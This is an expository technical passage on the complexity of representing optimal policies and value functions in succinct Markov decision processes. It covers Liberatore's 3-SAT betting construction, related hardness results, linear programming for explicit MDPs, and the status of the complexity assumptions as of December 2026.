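Liberatore constructs an MDP in which the agent bets on whether a 3-CNF, a CNF with three literals per clause, is satisfiable. For n variables, a run goes as follows:

1. Chance draws literals one at a time, with all 2n literals equally likely. Every three literals form a clause, and chance draws (2n)³ clauses, which is enough to write any 3-CNF formula over these variables.
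2. The agent sees the whole formula and bets "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".
3. Chance gives each variable a random value.

The agent triggers each draw and gets no reward if it acts out of turn. The only reward comes at the end. Answering "unsatisfiable" gives a reward of 2 whatever the formula is. Answering "satisfiable" gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random values make the formula true and 1 if they don't.

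If k of the 2ⁿ possible assignments satisfy the formula, betting "satisfiable" earns on average

[(2ⁿ − k) · 1 + k · 2ⁿ⁺¹] / 2ⁿ = 1 + k · (2 − 1/2ⁿ).

This is 1 when k = 0 and more than 2 otherwise, so the best bet is always the true one. The prize has to grow with n because otherwise a single satisfying assignment out of 2ⁿ would hardly affect the average.

The robot's variables b, p and d give an example with n = 3. Eight clauses mention each variable once, and each clause is false in exactly one state. For instance, b ∨ p ∨ d is false only in state 000.

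| Formula | Satisfying assignments | "Unsatisfiable" earns | "Satisfiable" earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight clauses | none | 2 | 1 |
| All except ¬b ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬d | 111 | 2 | 2.875 |
| The four clauses that rule out the driving states | 011, 100, 101, 111 | 2 | 8.5 |

This MDP has a short description. With n = 3, it draws 216 clauses (648 literals) at random, and a run takes 652 steps. (The horizon printed in the paper counts one draw per clause instead of three.) Each state records everything drawn so far, using 1,966 Boolean variables. The reward circuit is easy to evaluate because it only has to check one assignment against a list of clauses, but choosing the agent's bet is hard because it depends on all 2ⁿ assignments.

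### One circuit for every formula

The MDP depends only on n, and its random transitions can produce any formula, so a single optimal policy must bet correctly on every formula. Suppose that, for each n, a polynomial-size circuit computes this policy. We could then test whether a formula is satisfiable by repeating clauses until it has (2n)³ of them, writing it into the state, and reading the circuit's bet. These circuits would solve 3-SAT, so NP would be contained in P/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by the Karp–Lipton theorem.

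This argument holds even if a designer has unlimited time to find a circuit for each n, because it concerns whether a small optimal policy exists. The argument about compiled forms used switches in a similar way, but there a small network computed the policy and only answering questions about it was hard. In the betting MDP, choosing the action is itself hard.

Liberatore states the result for any polynomial-size data structure from which a program can compute the best action in polynomial time. Besides circuits, this covers decision trees, decision diagrams, rule lists and neural networks. The result also holds for policies that remember the past, because the state already contains the whole history.

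### Evaluating and finding small policies

An agent can only use a policy that fits in its memory, so a more practical aim is to find the best policy of a given size. The table shows how hard this is for succinct MDPs with short horizons. NP^PP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a certificate for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given immediate answers to PP problems.

| Question | Complexity |
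|---|---|
| Does this policy, given as a circuit, earn more than k on average? | PP-complete |
| Does some circuit of size at most z earn at least k? | NP^PP-complete |
| Does any policy, however large, earn at least k? | PSPACE-hard; PSPACE-complete if the policy may use the history |

Small games built from the robot's charging formula show where these classes come from. Suppose chance sets b, p and d at random, and the reward is 1 if the formula is true. The formula is true in four of the eight states, so the expected reward is 1/2. For any formula, the expected reward in such a game exceeds 1/2 exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula, and deciding whether they do is the standard PP problem. Evaluation is never harder than PP, because the expected reward is a sum over histories, and a program can compute the contribution of any one history in polynomial time.

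Now the agent sets b before chance sets p and d. With b = 1 the formula is true in three of the four remaining cases, and with b = 0 in only one, so the best reward is 3/4. For a general formula, it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether the agent can set its variables so that at least half of chance's assignments satisfy the formula. (The paper prints the required reward as 1 instead of 1/2.) Finding a small policy is no harder, because one can guess the circuit and evaluate it with a PP query.

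If the agent and chance take turns over many variables, the best expected reward is the value of a stochastic satisfiability formula, and computing that value is PSPACE-hard. Liberatore takes the PSPACE result from earlier work by Mundhenk and colleagues.

These results give another proof that small optimal policies don't always exist. If they did, limiting the size of the policy would never reduce the best reward. One could then answer the PSPACE-hard question by guessing a small circuit and evaluating it, so PSPACE would lie in NP^PP. Most complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be larger than NP^PP, even though NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. This proof doesn't use the assumption about P/poly, so the conclusion would still follow if only one of the two assumptions turned out to be false.

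The same reasoning works for other kinds of solution. If deciding whether a solution exists is harder than guessing a short one and checking it, some solvable problems have no short solution. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had used this argument in 1987 for agents that see only part of the state.

### Why the result needs an assumption

Liberatore also shows why an unconditional proof would be so difficult, since it would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE. Suppose instead that P = PSPACE, so that anything a computer can do with polynomial memory it can also do in polynomial time. With a short horizon, a program can compute the best expected reward from any point in a run with polynomial memory by exploring the possible futures one at a time. Under the assumption, this computation would also be possible in polynomial time, so the agent could use it at each step to compare its actions and take the best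 one. This procedure, written as a circuit, would be a small optimal policy.

Proving without assumptions that some of these MDPs have no small optimal policy would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but which has been an open problem for decades.

The argument assumes that the policy may depend on the history, because the best action in a state may change as the horizon approaches. Suppose the robot is in state 110, with a low battery and a parcel to deliver in time. With one step left it should drive, which succeeds with probability 3/4. With two steps left it should charge first and then drive, which always succeeds. Looking ahead gives the best action for each number of remaining steps, but not the best single action for a memoryless policy. Adding a step counter to the state removes the problem.

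### Models, policies and value functions

Instead of a policy, many reinforcement learning methods store a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state and, if the horizon is finite, for each number of remaining steps. If a program can list the possible results of every action, a small value function always gives a small policy, because the agent can look one step ahead and take the action with the highest average value.

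The reverse is not true. Suppose the environment randomly generates a formula and then an assignment, as in the betting MDP, but the agent doesn't bet, and the reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula. The agent has nothing to decide, so its policy is trivial. Once the formula has been generated, the value of the state is the fraction of assignments that satisfy it. A small circuit for the value function would therefore count the solutions of every formula of that size, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

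For MDPs whose actions have few enough outcomes to list, Liberatore proves that finding a value function of bounded size and given reward is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This problem is probably easier than finding a policy of bounded size. But searching for a value function may yield a worse policy, because it misses every good small policy whose value function is too large.

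In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) compare the model (the transition probabilities and rewards), the policy and the value function. They construct one family of MDPs from 3-SAT formulas and another from the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit on given inputs. The circuit value problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. Complexity theorists don't expect polynomial-size circuits to solve such problems if the number of layers stays constant as the input grows.

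| Problem built into the MDP | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | small shallow circuits | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit value | small shallow circuits | small shallow circuits | P-complete |

The results for 3-SAT, like Liberatore's, are about size. For the circuit value problem, the obstacle is depth, since a polynomial-size network with enough layers could represent the value function. Feng and Zhong show that networks with a constant number of layers, polynomial width and limited precision can represent everything that the table lists as small and shallow. They also show that these networks can't represent the rest unless they can compute everything in P.

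Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) had already constructed MDPs in which small shallow circuits of ordinary logic gates can represent the model but not the optimal values. Such circuits are a weak standard of comparison because they can't compute parity at polynomial size, although a small ReLU network can.

Feng and Zhong suggest that these differences may help explain why methods that learn a model often need less data than methods that learn a policy or value function directly. But they built their MDPs to contain hard problems, so the theorems show only that such differences can occur, not that they matter in ordinary tasks.

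### Short rules that take long to apply

The optimal policy for the betting MDP is to bet "satisfiable" exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. This rule can be written as a short logical formula with a quantifier. Such a short description is consistent with Liberatore's theorem, which concerns policies that are both small and quick to run, because applying the rule requires solving a 3-SAT problem before every bet.

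With quantifiers, every succinct MDP with a short horizon has an optimal policy with a fairly short description in logic. Deciding whether an action is best, given the history, takes polynomial memory, and a QBF of polynomial size can express any computation of that kind. Applying the policy may still be hard. Liberatore describes the same choice between computing a whole policy in advance, which may not fit in memory, and computing only the next action, which is NP-hard and has to be done again at every step.

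*Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) studies this trade-off for agents that can't see the whole state. A knowledge-based program branches on what the agent knows, with conditions such as "if you know that component 2 is broken". The agent tracks every state it might be in, and knows a fact if that fact is true in all of them. A standard policy branches only on the agent's latest observation.

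In one example, an agent has to get three components working. For each component in turn, the program has two rules: test the component if its condition is unknown, and repair it if it is known to be broken. Suppose the agent initially knows that at least one of components 2 and 3 is broken, and that component 1 works exactly when both of the others do. Component 1 must then be broken, so the agent repairs it without a test. It then tests component 2. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, and the agent repairs it, again without a test. If component 2 is broken, the agent repairs it and then has to test component 3.

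The equivalent standard policy has to spell out the results of these deductions:

1. Repair component 1 and test component 2.
2. If component 2 works, repair component 3.
3. Otherwise, repair component 2, test component 3, and repair it if it is broken.

With three components, this is no longer than the program, but in other problems the standard policy can be exponentially longer. Lang and Zanuttini prove this for programs without loops, assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly. Their program reads a hidden 3-CNF formula and either builds a satisfying assignment or makes sure none exists. A small standard policy that did the same would be a small circuit for 3-SAT.

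With loops, a short standard policy can solve this problem, because it can run a search algorithm. But knowledge-based programs are still shorter in some cases, and the proof needs no assumption. Three Boolean variables have eight states but 255 non-empty sets of states, and a knowledge-based program can respond differently to each set. With n variables, such a program can run for 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps and then stop. A small standard policy has far fewer combinations of variable values and positions in the policy, so if it ran for that long, it would repeat a combination and never stop.

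These short programs can take more computation to run, since checking each condition may require a difficult deduction. They can also be hard to find. Deciding whether a program of bounded size can reach the goal is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy if the program has no loops. If loops are allowed, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

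### Trained networks and near-optimal policies

Liberatore's theorem limits how good a small network's policy can be. In the betting MDP, unless NP lies in P/poly, networks of polynomial size must bet wrongly on some formulas for infinitely many n. The theorem doesn't limit representing the policy that a trained network computes, because a network that fits in memory is already a small circuit, although compiling that policy may still make it much larger.

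These mistakes may barely affect the reward. With n = 3, a given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and all 216 clauses with probability (7/8)²¹⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. There are only eight assignments, so a random formula is almost never satisfiable. The policy "always bet unsatisfiable" earns exactly 2, which is within 10⁻¹¹ of the best possible reward. An optimal policy has to be large only because it must also bet correctly on formulas that almost never occur. Small decision trees for ordinary problems can likewise come close to the optimal reward.

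But approximation doesn't always help. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, present a fixed family of succinct MDPs whose optimal policies and value functions have no small representation. The result, which assumes that PSPACE does not lie in P/poly, also covers policies that come only within a polynomial factor of the optimal value. Liberatore points out that this improves on his own result by covering approximate policies and needing a weaker assumption. The rewards in these MDPs are also simpler, since they are linear in the state variables.

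Allender and colleagues connect their result to Arthur–Merlin games, and this shows how even a rough approximation can be hard to represent. In these games, Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a question is "yes". Arthur can only toss coins and do polynomial-time checks. Every PSPACE question has a game of this kind that Merlin can win almost every time if the answer is "yes", but almost never if it is "no".

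In the corresponding MDP, the agent plays Merlin, the random transitions are Arthur's coin tosses, and the starting state contains the question. If a small circuit achieved even 1/n of the best winning probability from every starting state, one could run it a polynomial number of times and check whether it ever won. This would reveal the answer with high probability, so PSPACE would lie in P/poly.

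So some environments have good small policies and others probably don't. The theorems don't show which kind a practical problem belongs to. If a search finds a good small policy, then the problem has one, but a search that fails may just have been too short.

### MDPs that list their states

None of this applies to an explicit MDP, which lists every state and transition. A table with one action per state is never larger than the MDP itself, and linear programming finds an optimal one in polynomial time. With a discount factor γ and rewards R(s, a), the linear program has one unknown V(s) per state. It minimizes the sum of all V(s), subject to

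V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ · (the average of V over the next states, weighted by their probabilities)

for every state s and action a. In the solution, V(s) is the best achievable reward from s, and an action is optimal exactly when the two sides of its inequality are equal.

For the robot, this gives nine unknowns and 18 inequalities. With the earlier reward of 1 per decision until it gets stranded, and γ = 0.9, the solution is V = 10 in the eight ordinary states and 0 in "stranded". For driving on a low battery, the right side is 1 + 0.9 × 3/4 × 10 = 7.75, which is less than 10, so that action is never optimal. Charging gives 10, as does driving on a full battery. The solution therefore gives the optimal actions in all eight states, including those the robot never visits.

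On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial-time methods were only weakly polynomial, because the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the input. For an explicit MDP, the new algorithm's number of operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions. It doesn't grow if the robot's probability of getting stranded is 0.2500000001 instead of 0.25. Yinyu Ye had already proved such a bound for MDPs with a fixed discount factor, so the new result matters mainly when the discount factor is part of the input or there is no discounting.

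Faster linear programming doesn't make succinct MDPs tractable. Their linear programs have one unknown per state, which makes 2¹⁹⁶⁶ unknowns for the betting MDP with n = 3. A method that takes time polynomial in the number of states still takes time exponential in the number of variables. Faster linear programming also can't make an optimal policy smaller.

Explicit problems with an opponent as well as chance now have faster algorithms too. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists algorithms from October that solve stochastic games in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games where both players see everything. If people could load parcels onto the robot whenever they liked, its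 problem would be a small game of this type. A game described by circuits would still have exponentially many states.

### The assumptions as of December 2026

AI systems solved several famous problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but nobody has publicly settled the assumptions behind these theorems. A proof that NP does not lie in P/poly would also prove P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow wrote on December 3 that P versus NP is still open, that nobody has a good approach to it, and that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime (Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026)). But Scott Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt a proof was not far off, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). They also report rumours of unpublished AI results, mainly about cryptography.

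Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not make Liberatore's theorem unconditional. P/poly contains more than P, so NP could lie in P/poly even if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the betting MDP would have small optimal policies, but the result of Allender and colleagues could still hold, because PSPACE might still not be contained in P/poly.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, but OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026)). Optimal policies in the betting MDP therefore have circuits with fewer than 2^(εn) gates for every ε > 0, once n is large enough. The circuits' size doesn't grow exponentially in n, but it may still grow faster than any polynomial. The refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The algorithm behind the refutation probably won't speed up the solvers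 used to explain and verify policies. Fortnow expects it never to beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind modern SAT solvers (Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026)).

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which raised Aaronson's confidence to 96%. The result has a direct consequence for computing expected rewards. The proofs show that circuits using only addition and multiplication need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry from each row with no two in the same column.

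Suppose that n robots choose among n docks one after another. Robot i goes to dock j with probability aᵢⱼ and otherwise stays where it is, and the reward is 1 if every dock gets exactly one robot and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the permanent of the table of probabilities, which for three robots is a sum of six products. No circuit that uses only additions and multiplications and has size polynomial in n can compute it from the probabilities. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

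Circuits of logic gates may be more powerful than algebraic circuits because they can work with the individual digits of the probabilities. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the algebraic result therefore doesn't imply a similar limit for logic circuits. The theorems of Liberatore and of Allender and colleagues allow policies and value functions to use logic circuits, so those theorems still depend on their assumptions.
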